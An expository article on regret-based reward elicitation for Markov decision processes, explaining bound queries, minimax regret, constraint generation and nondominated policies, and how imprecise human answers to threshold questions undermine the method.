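# Reward elicitation from imprecise human answers to bound queries

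## Background: planning with an unknown reward, and the bound query

Reward elicitation, a problem in decision theory and artificial intelligence, is the task of finding out what a person values by asking questions, so that a computer system can plan on that person's behalf. The system usually has or can learn a model of how the world responds to its actions, but it lacks the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation to express how good or bad it is for that person. One of the simplest questions the system can ask is a bound query, a yes-or-no question about whether one of these numbers is at least b. People know their own values only roughly and sometimes answer wrongly, but the standard method treats every answer as a hard fact about the reward. It can therefore produce a bad plan with no indication of uncertainty.

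### Planning with a known reward

The setting is a Markov decision process, which models repeated action with partly random effects. It has a set of states and a set of actions. When the system takes action a in state s, it collects a reward r(s,a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a). The process is called Markov because this probability depends only on the current state and action. A distribution α gives the chance of starting in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as the same reward now.

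One example of a planning problem is a device that helps a forgetful person wash their hands. The state records which steps the person has finished and how long they have been standing still. The device can wait, speak a prompt or call a carer. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random, and its value is the expected sum of the discounted rewards it collects. Once the rewards are specified, finding the policy with the highest value is a routine computation. Specifying the rewards is harder, and Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, name cognitive assistance as a domain where this requires difficult human judgements.

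The value of a policy can also be written in a second form, which makes the effect of an unknown reward easy to see. Instead of following the rewards step by step, count how often the policy uses each state-action pair (one action taken in one state), with later uses discounted. This count is the pair's occupancy frequency:

f(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ]

The term in curly brackets equals 1 if the policy takes a in s at step t, and 0 otherwise. Each use of the pair earns r(s,a), so the value of the policy is

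V = Σ_{s,a} f(s,a) · r(s,a)

A policy's value is linear in the reward. If the reward for one state-action pair (s,a) is off by 0.1, the policy's value is off by 0.1 times f(s,a), so the reward for a pair that the policy never reaches has no effect on its value.

A list of non-negative numbers has to meet one further condition before it can be the occupancy frequencies of some policy. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard flow constraint, which must hold for every state s:

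Σ_a f(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′,a′) · f(s′,a′)

The left side is the total discounted time spent in s, and the right side is the probability of starting in s plus the discounted arrivals from all states. Summing the constraint over all states gives total = 1 + γ · total, so total occupancy is always 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Any f that meets the constraint corresponds to a policy. Dividing f(s,a) by the sum of f over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in s.

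The papers that developed bound queries print this constraint differently. Regan and Boutilier define E as the transition matrix with 1 subtracted from each self-transition probability, and then require γEᵀf + α = 0 (they write β for α). No policy can meet this condition, though the argument for this is not from the literature. Every row of E sums to zero, so adding the condition up over the states gives Σα = 0, but α is a probability distribution and sums to 1. This looks like a slip of notation, because discounting the transition probabilities before subtracting the 1 gives the standard constraint.

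### Why people cannot simply write the reward down

The carer of the forgetful person can easily tell the device's designer that a needless prompt is annoying and that a needless call is worse, but the best plan depends on how much worse. The device should give up and call early if a call is as bad as three prompts, but keep trying if it is as bad as thirty. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier describe translating general preferences into precise quantities as extremely difficult, and point out that the work may need repeating for each new user. They add that a system generally cannot learn rewards from experience, as it can transition probabilities, except for simple objectives with an observable measure. Their *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009) starts from the same complaint and aims to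 ask for only as much precision about rewards as a good policy requires.

Another difficulty is the number of state-action pairs. With five actions, six yes-or-no features make 64 states and require 320 rewards, while ten features require 5,120. In practice the burden is often lighter, because rewards have structure. Regan and Boutilier observe that the reward typically depends on only a few of the features, often as a simple sum. A handful of numbers then determines the whole table, though somebody still has to supply them.

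The third difficulty is that people do not naturally separate an action's immediate reward from its later consequences. The reward r(s,a) covers only what the action is worth at that moment, and the planner computes the later consequences. Suppose γ is 0.9, and one action earns 0 now but leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, for a long-run value of 9. Another action earns 0.8 at every step, for a long-run value of 8. Asked how good the first action is, most people would presumably rate it highly, although its reward is 0. If the designer records its reward as 0.9, the planner counts the later benefit twice.

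There is evidence that experts make a version of this mistake. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed practitioners of reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a system learns a policy from rewards) as they designed reward functions. The experts typically weighed the relative goodness of each state-action pair on its own, which led them to specify the wrong task, because the learning algorithm maximises the cumulative sum of rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked eleven practitioners to choose between finished reward functions. Showing them a score of how well each function agreed with a person's ranking of outcomes raised the rate at which they picked one that produced a good policy by 41%, compared with showing them the reward functions alone. The sample is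 small, but the result fits the view that even specialists cannot reliably predict behaviour from the numbers in a reward function.

Booth and colleagues' finding is a particular problem for bound queries, because answering one requires exactly this kind of judgement about a single pair. Their experts were designing rewards, not answering queries, so we can only guess how far the confusion carries over. It would still be prudent to tell the respondent, the person who answers the queries, to leave out later consequences.

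### The bound query and the feasible reward set

A system can often plan well without knowing the full reward function. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, explains that some outcomes cannot occur in the situation at hand, so their values do not affect the decision, and others affect it so little that learning their values is not worth the effort. The system therefore needs a kind of question that narrows down only the rewards that affect its decision, and only as precisely as the decision requires.

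A bound query has the form "Is r(s,a) ≥ b?", where b is the threshold. The respondent only has to compare the reward with b, not produce a number. Even so, a question like "Is a needless prompt worth at least 0.7?" is strange, because the scale has no meaning outside the model.

A bound query can be posed as a standard gamble, an older method from decision analysis. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, describe it as a choice between an outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best possible outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1−l. If the best outcome has value 1 and the worst has value 0, the lottery is worth l · 1 + (1−l) · 0 = l, so a respondent who prefers the sure outcome reveals that its value is at least l. For the hand-washing device, the question is whether the carer would prefer one needless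 prompt for certain or a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome possible at a single step and a 30% chance of the worst. For rewards on a scale from r_min to r_max, the probability that matches a bound b is l = (b − r_min)/(r_max − r_min).

The translation works only if the respondent judges a lottery by the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires, and if everybody agrees which outcomes are best and worst. The respondent must also still make a fine judgement. Somebody who cannot tell whether a prompt is worth 0.70 or 0.75 will hardly notice the difference between a 70% and a 75% lottery.

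The system tracks the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the answers it has accepted so far. Before any query, this might be every function with values between 0 and 1. A "yes" raises the lower bound on one reward to b, and a "no" lowers the upper bound to b. Each reward therefore has its own reward interval, and the feasible set is a box with one dimension per state-action pair. Wang and Boutilier use the fact that it remains a box however many standard gambles the respondent answers. Other kinds of evidence, such as a comparison of two whole policies, constrain several rewards at once and so cut off corners of the box at a slant.

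The idea is widely used beyond queries of this kind. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits the weights of a reward function by using preference queries to narrow a feasible region. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from the behaviour of imperfect demonstrators. They keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a declared amount, and they prove that this set can only shrink as demonstrations accumulate. They also state that their method assumes no constraint excludes the rewards being sought, an assumption that bound queries share. If a false constraint does exclude the true reward, later correct answers cannot restore it, because the set never grows.

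### Regret

While the feasible reward set contains more than one function, "the policy with the highest value" has no definite meaning. The usual replacement starts from regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best policy for a given reward function. Write f and g for the occupancy frequencies of two policies, and r·f for the sum of f(s,a) · r(s,a) over all pairs. In the notation of Regan and Boutilier, with 𝓡 for the feasible reward set:

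- Regret: R(f, r) = max_g r·g − r·f
- Max regret: MR(f, 𝓡) = max over r in 𝓡 of R(f, r)
- Minimax regret: MMR(𝓡) = min_f MR(f, 𝓡)

Minimax regret can be pictured as a game in which the system picks a policy and an opponent then picks the feasible reward function under which that policy loses the most value relative to the optimal policy. That loss is the policy's max regret, and the minimax-regret policy keeps it as small as possible. Kim and colleagues call the same quantity the suboptimality gap, but they scale occupancy to sum to 1, so their figures are max regret multiplied by 1−γ.

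The respondent cares about true regret, the regret of the chosen policy under their actual reward function. The system cannot compute true regret, but if the actual reward function lies in the feasible set, true regret cannot exceed max regret, which is the worst case over that set. This guarantee makes the method attractive, and it requires no assumption about which rewards are likely. As Wang and Boutilier note, more information can only help, because the worst case over a smaller set is never worse. The system can keep asking until minimax regret is acceptably low.

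### A two-action example

The following example is original, and its numbers are calculated from the definitions. It has one state, two actions, A and B, and a γ of 0.9. Total occupancy is therefore 10, which the policy divides between A and B. The system is given the reward for A, 0.5, but only a range for B, from 0 to 1. The respondent's actual reward for B is 0.6, so the best policy is always to take B.

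Let x be the share of occupancy that a policy gives to B, and r_B the reward of B. The policy's value is 5 + 10x(r_B − 0.5). If r_B is above 0.5, the best policy always chooses B, and the regret is 10(1−x)(r_B − 0.5), which reaches its maximum of 5(1−x) at r_B = 1. If r_B is below 0.5, the best policy always chooses A, and the regret is 10x(0.5 − r_B), which reaches its maximum of 5x at r_B = 0. Max regret is the greater of 5x and 5(1−x), which is smallest when the two are equal, at x = 0.5.

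| Policy | Regret if r_B = 0 | Regret if r_B = 0.6 (the truth) | Regret if r_B = 1 | Max regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Always B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A and B equally | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

So the minimax-regret policy tosses a fair coin at every step, and its max regret is 2.5. The older maximin criterion picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Here that policy is always A, because A guarantees a total of 5 and any use of B guarantees less. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy under the same reward function, so always A has a regret of 5 if B turns out to be worth 1.

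Now the system asks whether the reward of B is at least 0.5, and the respondent correctly answers "yes". This shrinks the reward interval of B to the range from 0.5 to 1. Always taking B is at least as good as any other policy for every reward in that range, so minimax regret drops to zero after a single query, even though the exact reward of B is still unknown. The 0.5 threshold achieves this because it equals the reward of A, the point at which the better action changes. A correct "no" to "is B at least 0.7?" would have left the range from 0 to 0.7. The minimax-regret policy would then take B two times in seven, with a max regret of 10/7, or about 1.43.

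### Three meanings of "imprecise"

This literature uses the word "imprecise" for different things. Regan and Boutilier use the term "imprecise reward Markov decision process" for a problem with a set of feasible reward functions instead of a single one. The imprecision is in what the system has learned so far. In the example, a respondent may know that B is worth 0.6 and answer every query correctly, but the problem is still "imprecise" in this sense until the system has asked enough queries.

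A respondent may also know the value only roughly. Somebody who would place B "around 0.6, give or take 0.1" can reject a threshold of 0.9 without hesitation, but at 0.55 the answer might go either way. The trouble is concentrated near the true value, and in the example this is uncomfortable, since the one threshold that settles the decision is only 0.1 away from it. (True regret takes for granted that there is an exact value for the respondent to be unsure about. For some people and some outcomes that may be a fiction.)

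A respondent who knows the value may also answer wrongly by misreading the question, losing concentration or pressing the wrong key. The chance of such a slip need not depend on the threshold. Boutilier models errors of this sort by giving each type of query a fixed probability of a false "yes" and another of a false "no". These probabilities don't depend on how far the threshold is from the true value, so the respondent is as likely to err on a threshold of 0.1 as on one of 0.55.

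Real respondents presumably do both. More correct answers fix the first kind of imprecision, but rough knowledge and random slips can add false constraints to the feasible reward set. These two are the kinds of imprecision that matter here.

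## Elicitation when every answer is correct

The simplest respondent to plan for knows every reward exactly and never makes a mistake. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) developed a method for this respondent and tested it on one-off choices such as renting a car. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier) then adapted the method to Markov decision processes. The method needs few queries relative to the size of the problem, but some of them require very fine judgements.

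### The elicitation loop

The system starts with a box-shaped feasible reward set 𝓡 and a level of regret τ that the respondent finds acceptable. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the minimax-regret policy f for the current 𝓡. The computation also produces the opponent's reply, which consists of the reward function r in 𝓡 under which f loses the most and the policy g that is optimal for r.
2. If the max regret of f is at most τ, stop and use f.
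3. Otherwise, pick a state-action pair and ask whether its reward is at least b, where b is the midpoint of its reward interval.
4. Cut the reward interval at b according to the answer, and go back to step 1.

With a threshold at the midpoint, either answer halves the interval, but the midpoint may not be the threshold that matters for the decision. In the two-action example, it happened to equal the reward of A, so one answer was enough. If A had been worth 0.7, the system would have needed three answers ("yes" at 0.5, "no" at 0.75 and "no" at 0.625) to establish that A is better, while a single query at 0.7 would have been enough.

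Every threshold lies inside the current interval, so either answer is compatible with the respondent's earlier answers. Boutilier and colleagues note that none of their strategies poses a query that a person could answer inconsistently. This is convenient when the answers are correct, but it also means that a wrong answer never produces a contradiction.

### Computing the minimax-regret policy

Step 1 is the hard part because f has to do well against every one of the infinitely many reward functions in 𝓡. Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, which starts with a few of the opponent's possible replies and adds others only as needed. The method alternates between two optimisation problems.

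The master problem finds the best policy against the replies stored so far, (r₁, g₁), (r₂, g₂) and so on:

minimise δ over f and δ, subject to
- δ ≥ r_i·g_i − r_i·f for every stored reply i
- the flow constraint on f

Each r_i and g_i is a fixed list of numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Its result δ may be too low but never too high, because the opponent may have better replies that the system has not stored yet. The subproblem therefore takes the policy f from the master problem and finds the opponent's best reply among all feasible reward functions and policies. If the regret from that reply equals δ, then f is the minimax-regret policy. If the regret is higher, the reply gives the constraint that the current solution violates most, and the system stores the reply and solves the master problem again.

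The two-action example takes only a few rounds. The system starts from always A, so x, the share of occupancy given to B, is 0. The opponent's best reply is r_B = 1 with the policy always B, for a regret of 5. Storing this reply adds the constraint δ ≥ 5(1−x), and the master problem's solution becomes always B, with δ = 0. In the subproblem, always B has a regret of 5 when r_B = 0, which adds δ ≥ 5x. With both constraints, the master problem's solution is x = 0.5 and δ = 2.5. The subproblem also gives 2.5, so the computation ends with the fair coin after storing two replies. Larger problems also need few constraints. In the car-rental problem of Boutilier and colleagues, which has about 62 billion configurations, 63 were enough.

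The subproblem is harder than the master problem because both r and g are unknown, and the regret contains their product r·g. Regan and Boutilier remove the product by describing the opponent's policy through the value V(s) of each state instead of through its occupancy frequencies:

maximise α·V − r·f over V, Q, I and r, subject to
- Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s,a) · V(s′)
- V(s) ≥ Q(s,a)
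- V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + M(s,a) · (1 − I(s,a))
- Σ_a I(s,a) = 1, with every I(s,a) equal to 0 or 1
- r ∈ 𝓡

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the opponent's policy afterwards. I(s,a) equals 1 for the one action the opponent chooses in s. For that action, the term with M disappears, so V(s) must equal Q(s,a). M is so large that the inequality has no effect for the other actions. Without the third line, the program could make V, and therefore the regret, arbitrarily large.

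This is a mixed-integer program, meaning that some of its variables must be whole numbers, and it needs one such variable for every state-action pair. Solution times climb steeply with the number of states. Kevin Regan's research proposal, also titled *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describes the exact method as effective for fewer than ten states. A better formulation probably would not prevent this steep growth in general, since Xu and Mannor showed in 2009 that computing minimax regret is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

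The 2009 work therefore also tests a linear relaxation, which lets I(s,a) take any value between 0 and 1. The program is then linear and much faster to solve, but V may include a fraction of M and so be far too high. The reward function r it returns is still feasible, so the system can discard V, solve the ordinary planning problem for r, and compute f's actual regret under r. In tests on random problems, the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%.

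The relaxation may miss the worst feasible reward function, so any error is an underestimate of the policy's max regret. If the system stops as soon as the relaxed figure falls below τ, the true max regret may still be above τ. Regan acknowledges in the proposal that there is no bound on the error.

### Faster computation with nondominated policies

In their 2010 paper, Regan and Boutilier eliminate the mixed-integer program by observing that the opponent needs only nondominated policies, those optimal for at least one reward function in 𝓡. Let Γ be the set of these policies. For each g in Γ, the system solves a small linear program to find the feasible reward function that gives g the greatest advantage over f, then keeps the g with the greatest advantage.

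When 𝓡 is a box, there is even a formula for this advantage (a direct consequence of the definitions, not taken from the paper). Write u(s,a) and l(s,a) for the upper and lower bounds on a reward. Then the greatest advantage of g over f is

Σ_{g>f} (g(s,a) − f(s,a)) · u(s,a) − Σ_{f>g} (f(s,a) − g(s,a)) · l(s,a)

The first sum covers the pairs that g uses more than f does, and the opponent sets their rewards as high as possible. The second sum covers the pairs that g uses less, and the opponent sets their rewards as low as possible. Pairs that the two policies use equally appear in neither sum.

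On very small random problems, with three to seven states and five actions, the new method took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer program. But the system first has to find Γ. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm for this, πWitness, starts with a single policy that is optimal for an arbitrary reward function. It then considers small deviations, in which the system takes a different action in one state and then returns to the original policy. If some feasible reward function makes such a deviation better than every policy found so far, the algorithm adds the optimal policy for that reward function. When no such deviation remains, Γ is complete.

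How long this takes depends mostly on how many separate numbers make up the reward function. Regan and Boutilier ran πWitness on random problems with 64 states and obtained these averages over 20 runs:

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states matters much less. When the reward depended on only two features, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from about 3 to about 11.

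With more reward parameters, the system has to make do with a subset Γ̃ of the nondominated policies. Let V_Γ(r) be the value of the best policy in Γ under r, and V_Γ̃(r) the value of the best policy in the subset. The value error of the subset is the largest gap between the two:

e = max over r in 𝓡 of V_Γ(r) − V_Γ̃(r)

An opponent restricted to Γ̃ can cause less regret, so the computed minimax regret is too low by at most e. Regan and Boutilier also prove that the max regret of the resulting policy exceeds the true minimax regret by at most 2e.

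The factor of two turns out to be unnecessary, by a short argument that is not in the paper. Write M̃(f) for the max regret of f against the restricted opponent. For any policy f, the true max regret MR(f) lies between M̃(f) and M̃(f) + e. Let f̃ be the policy that minimises M̃ and f* the true minimax-regret policy. Then

MR(f̃) ≤ M̃(f̃) + e ≤ M̃(f*) + e ≤ MR(f*) + e

The middle step holds because f̃ minimises M̃, so the policy's max regret is within e of the best possible. In the two-action example, suppose the system keeps only the policy always A. The value error e is then 5, because at r_B = 1 always B is worth 10 and always A is worth 5. The restricted opponent cannot cause always A any regret, so the system computes a minimax regret of 0 and chooses always A, whose true max regret is 5. Adding e to the computed figure gives the true max regret exactly in this example. Without that correction,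 the result would wrongly indicate that always A is a perfect policy.

πWitness does not say how large e is if it stops early. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) supplies an algorithm that does. Each retained policy is the best one in Γ̃ for some region of 𝓡, and within that region the error is a convex function, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Regan and Boutilier therefore check only the corners, add the optimal policy for the corner with the largest error, and stop when the error at every corner is small enough. In their tests with random problems, the error fell to under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies.

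In the same paper, the subset changes during elicitation. Every answer shrinks 𝓡, and some policies that used to be optimal for a feasible reward function no longer are. The system replaces these with new ones. It stops when M̃(f̃) + e ≤ τ. The policy's true max regret is then at most τ, because it is no larger than M̃(f̃) + e by the first inequality in the chain above.

### Choosing which reward to ask about

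Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing the state-action pair in step 3. Both come from the earlier work of Boutilier and colleagues, and both start from the length of the reward interval:

Δ(s,a) = u(s,a) − l(s,a)

The first rule, halve the largest gap, picks the pair with the greatest Δ(s,a). For one-off choices with n unknown parameters, Boutilier and colleagues prove that minimax regret under this rule is at most τ after n·log₂(m/τ) queries, where m is an initial bound on minimax regret computed from the interval lengths.

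A similar guarantee holds for Markov decision processes, although the following derivation is not from the literature. Suppose that no interval is longer than w, and that the system uses the policy that is optimal when every reward sits at the midpoint of its interval. Each true reward differs from its midpoint by at most w/2. This difference can lower the value of the chosen policy by at most w/2 times its total occupancy of 1/(1−γ), and raise the value of a competing policy by at most the same amount. Minimax regret is therefore at most w/(1−γ). Every n queries halve w, so minimax regret drops to τ or less after at most n·⌈log₂(w/((1−γ)τ))⌉ queries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 50 rewards between 0 and 1, a γ of 0.95 and a τ of 0.1, the bound is 400 queries.

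Regret may keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, which is one reason to set τ above zero. For example, if A and B are both worth 1/3, repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 never produces a threshold of exactly 1/3, so the interval for B always extends to both sides of A's reward.

The second rule, current solution, takes into account how much each reward matters. It picks the pair that maximises

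max{ f(s,a) · Δ(s,a), g(s,a) · Δ(s,a) }

where f and g are the system's policy and the opponent's policy from step 1. Suppose one pair has an interval of length 1 but neither policy uses it more than 0.01 times, and another has an interval of only 0.2 but the opponent's policy uses it 5 times. Under the first rule the system asks about the rarely used pair. Under the current-solution rule the scores are 0.01 and 1, so it asks about the other one. The version in *Robust Online Optimization* uses only f as the weight.

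The rule does not guarantee progress at every step because, as Boutilier and colleagues explain, only one of the two answers is sure to reduce the opponent's advantage. That answer raises the lower bound on something the system has chosen, or lowers the upper bound on something the opponent has chosen. Judging by the formula for the advantage of g over f, the rule's weights are not quite right either, because the advantage depends on the difference between g(s,a) and f(s,a). A pair that both policies use heavily and equally gets a high score, although no answer about it can change the advantage. This may waste some queries, but the rule still did well in practice.

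### How well it works

Researchers test the method by drawing a true reward function at random, hiding it from the system and using it to compute every answer. Boutilier and colleagues state that their simulated users answer all queries accurately. The experiments in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* also use the true reward function to generate the responses.

The first of these experiments used 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, max regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50 queries, and the system needed the rest mainly to prove that the policy was good. Maximin policies had considerably higher true regret.

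The system reached this point with most of the reward function still uncertain. At the end of elicitation, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length under the current-solution rule, compared with 15.6% under the halve-the-largest-gap rule. Halving the largest gap reduced regret more slowly, even though it narrowed the intervals far more.

The second experiment concerned a computing centre that divides three units of resources between two servers as demand changes. This problem has 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. Max regret and true regret were both close to zero after 200 queries, and on average the system asked about only 106.5 different pairs, or 12% of them. When it used maximin policies to choose its queries, it asked about 68% of the pairs. (The respondent in this problem would be a server that works out each answer by optimisation and simulation.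 Such answers are expensive but plausibly exact, so the assumption of a perfect respondent is easier to accept than it would be for a carer.)

Boutilier and colleagues had found the same pattern in one-off choices. In the car-rental problem, the current-solution rule cut minimax regret from 18% of the optimal value to under 2% in 80 queries, even with only five seconds to compute each query and an approximate policy. On small problems, the rule nearly matched a much slower one that works out the effect of every possible query before choosing.

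For a human respondent, the distribution of queries matters as much as their number. In the random problems, the system never asked about most of the pairs, but it asked up to eight times about a few that strongly affected the decision. Each query is at the midpoint of the reward's remaining interval, so each answer halves that interval. By the eighth query about the same reward, the interval is 1/128 of its original length, and the true reward is within 1/256 of the original length from the query's threshold. If the reward was initially somewhere between 0 and 1, the respondent has to notice a difference of less than 0.004. A human would be guessing at that point, although a simulated respondent can still answer correctly.

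### Additive rewards and the hand-washing device

*Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier) develops special query rules and planning algorithms for reward functions that are a sum of a few components. It evaluates them on problems in computing resources and assistive technology.

If the carer rates the components separately, with prompts on one scale and delays on another, the system cannot add the two ratings without a conversion between the scales. Boutilier and colleagues suggest finding the conversion with a few extra calibration queries, or with none if the respondent can express all the components in money.

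*Robust Online Optimization* tests additive rewards on a version of the hand-washing device, with a 14-step task and prompts of increasing intrusiveness. The reward function has four components: a large reward for finishing the task, a small one for each completed step, a small penalty for delay, and a penalty for each kind of prompt. Together they contain 12 unknown numbers. The system chooses bound queries by the current-solution rule, and the simulated carer answers them.

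Regan and Boutilier limited the time for computing minimax regret to one second per query, which was enough to consider fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. With a fixed subset of that size, regret stopped falling after about 40 queries, at roughly 18% of its initial level. They then let the system revise the subset for ten seconds while it waited for each answer. With these revisions, regret fell to 20% of its initial level after about 12 queries, instead of almost 35, and the system found the optimal policy after about 60.

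As in 2009, each answer becomes a hard constraint on 𝓡, and the paper describes no errors in the simulated answers. Sixty queries about 12 numbers average five per number, compared with fewer than two in the random problems. The additive structure shortens the questionnaire considerably, but it concentrates the queries on a few numbers. Halving an interval five times leaves it 1/32 of its original length, so the carer would need a fairly exact idea of what a prompt or a delay is worth.

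The method in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* avoids numerical thresholds. The system starts with only an order of the rewards and, while planning, asks a human tutor to compare sequences of rewards when it needs more information. Two sequences can be nearly equal in value, so close comparisons are still difficult.

### Unsure and noisy answers

The 2009 work briefly discusses respondents who fall short of this ideal in two places. One is a footnote that treats the reply "I'm not sure" to a bound query as indifference and proposes constraining the reward to within ε of the threshold. Regan's research proposal writes this constraint as b − δ ≤ r(s,a) ≤ b + δ. Boutilier and colleagues suggest much the same for "I don't know".

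This makes "I'm not sure" a very informative answer. Suppose the system asks whether B is worth at least 0.5, the respondent is unsure, and ε is 0.1. The interval for B shrinks from [0, 1] to [0.4, 0.6], and minimax regret drops from 2.5 to 0.5. The true reward, 0.6, is at the very edge of the new interval. An ε of 0.05 would have excluded it, and none of these sources explains how to choose ε. Somebody who has no idea what a prompt is worth, or who doesn't understand the question, will also say "I'm not sure", and the system will then record a precise estimate even though the respondent has none.

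The other remark is in the list of future work. Regan and Boutilier note that some Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to possible reward functions, already allow for noisy responses, and they call adding noise to the regret model an important direction. They name two approaches, "approximate indifference constraints" and "regret-based sensitivity analysis", but develop neither. The first presumably means leaving some slack around the threshold even after a plain "yes" or "no". The second might mean computing how much max regret would rise if one of the answers were wrong.

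Boutilier and colleagues had been more emphatic three years earlier. They called robustness to the errors users typically make critical for the widespread use of such tools, and said that user studies would be required. In their 2010 paper and in *Robust Online Optimization*, Regan and Boutilier instead list faster computation and other kinds of query as future work.

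## How precisely people answer threshold questions

Economists and health researchers have asked people threshold questions for decades. An economist might ask whether a household would pay at least £20 a year for a cleaner lake. A health researcher might ask whether a patient would rather live with an illness or take a treatment with a 90% chance of a cure. Boutilier and colleagues called in 2006 for user studies of the errors people make, and researchers in these two fields have run similar studies. But their participants valued lotteries, public goods and states of health rather than the reward of an action in a state, so applying the figures to rewards takes some judgement.

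### The range in which people are unsure

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, measured how wide a range of thresholds leaves people unsure. They analysed the answers of 79 people at the University of Nottingham, who valued 33 lotteries between them, such as a 60% chance of £35 and otherwise £17. For each lottery, the participant received a table of cash sums rising in 50-pence steps from the lowest prize to the highest. Beside each sum, they marked whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. They also had to mark where they would switch from the lottery to the money, because the experimenters later picked a row at random and paid out accordingly. Such a table amounts to a full set of bound queries about the lottery's cash value, with "not sure" as a permitted answer.

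For the average lottery, 87% of participants were unsure about at least some of the sums. These are the results for five lotteries that each gave a 40% chance of the higher prize:

| Prizes | Range of possible values | Average unsure range | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £18 or £14 | £4 | £1.00 | 25% |
| £19.50 or £13 | £6.50 | £1.66 | 26% |
| £21 or £12 | £9 | £2.23 | 25% |
| £24 or £10 | £14 | £3.82 | 27% |
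| £30 or £6 | £24 | £6.55 | 27% |

The unsure range grew almost exactly in proportion to the range of possible values. In other lotteries, it fell to about 15% of that range when one outcome was nearly certain. Butler and Loomes had earlier offered people two degrees of confidence in each direction, in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (2007) and again in *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*. According to Cubitt and colleagues, the unsure ranges in those two experiments covered 21% to 28% of the possible answers.

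A simple calculation, not taken from the literature, shows how soon ranges this wide affect the elicitation loop. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the respondent is unsure about every threshold within 0.125 of it, an unsure range of 25%. The first query, at 0.5, has a one in four chance of falling in that range. If the first answer is correct, the second query has a one in two chance. After two correct answers, the reward interval is only 0.25 wide, so its midpoint is always within 0.125 of the true reward, and the respondent is unsure about the third query and every later one. With an unsure range of 15%, the respondent is always unsure from the fourth query on. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, the system asked about some rewards up to eight times.

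In the two-action example, where B is worth 0.6, a respondent with an unsure range of 25% would be unsure about every threshold from 0.475 to 0.725, including 0.5, the threshold that settles the decision. A respondent with a range of 15% would be sure about 0.5. If the respondent with the wider range says "I'm not sure" at 0.48, assuming the reward is within 0.1 of the threshold rules out the true value.

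Practice did not make people more precise. Participants valued 14 of the lotteries a second time, after other tasks, and the average width of the unsure range changed by about 0.5%. For most lotteries the switching point was close to the middle of the unsure range, but for ten of the 33 it was significantly below the middle on average. The middle of the range is therefore a reasonable first guess at a person's value, though it is sometimes biased upward.

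The experimenters paid nobody for reporting the unsure range honestly, so a participant who guessed the purpose of the study could have marked a few rows as unsure just to be helpful. Cubitt and colleagues' best reply is that the unsure ranges predict how much people's switching points changed when they were asked again, and participants did have an incentive to report their switching points accurately. Across the repeated lotteries, the average unsure range accounts for 82% of the differences in how much switching points changed between the two askings. The link is much weaker for individual answers. After allowing for the features of the lottery, an unsure range that is £1 wider goes with a change in the switching point only about 11 pence larger.

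The reason people are unsure also matters, but the experiment does not identify it. Cubitt and colleagues suggest that people may be aware that their choice would vary if they faced it several times, or that they may lack good reasons for choosing either way, as someone may be unsure who the president of France is. Asking again and averaging the answers should help in the first case, but in the second it may only produce the same poorly founded answer.

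### Asking the same person twice

In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023), 500 online participants named a price for each of several lotteries with a prize between $15 and $25. They then stated how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of that price. This is a strict test, since 50 cents is only 2–3% of the prize, and participants were less than fully certain about 83% of their prices. When the same lottery came up again, they reported similar uncertainty (a correlation of 0.70). Prices they were less certain about tended to change more, but the rank correlation was only 0.27. The true relationship may be stronger, because a single change is a crude measure of how much someone's answers vary.

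Enke and Graeber screened out 53% of prospective participants for failing comprehension questions or attention checks. A carer answering the device's questions at the end of a shift would probably be less consistent than the people who remained.

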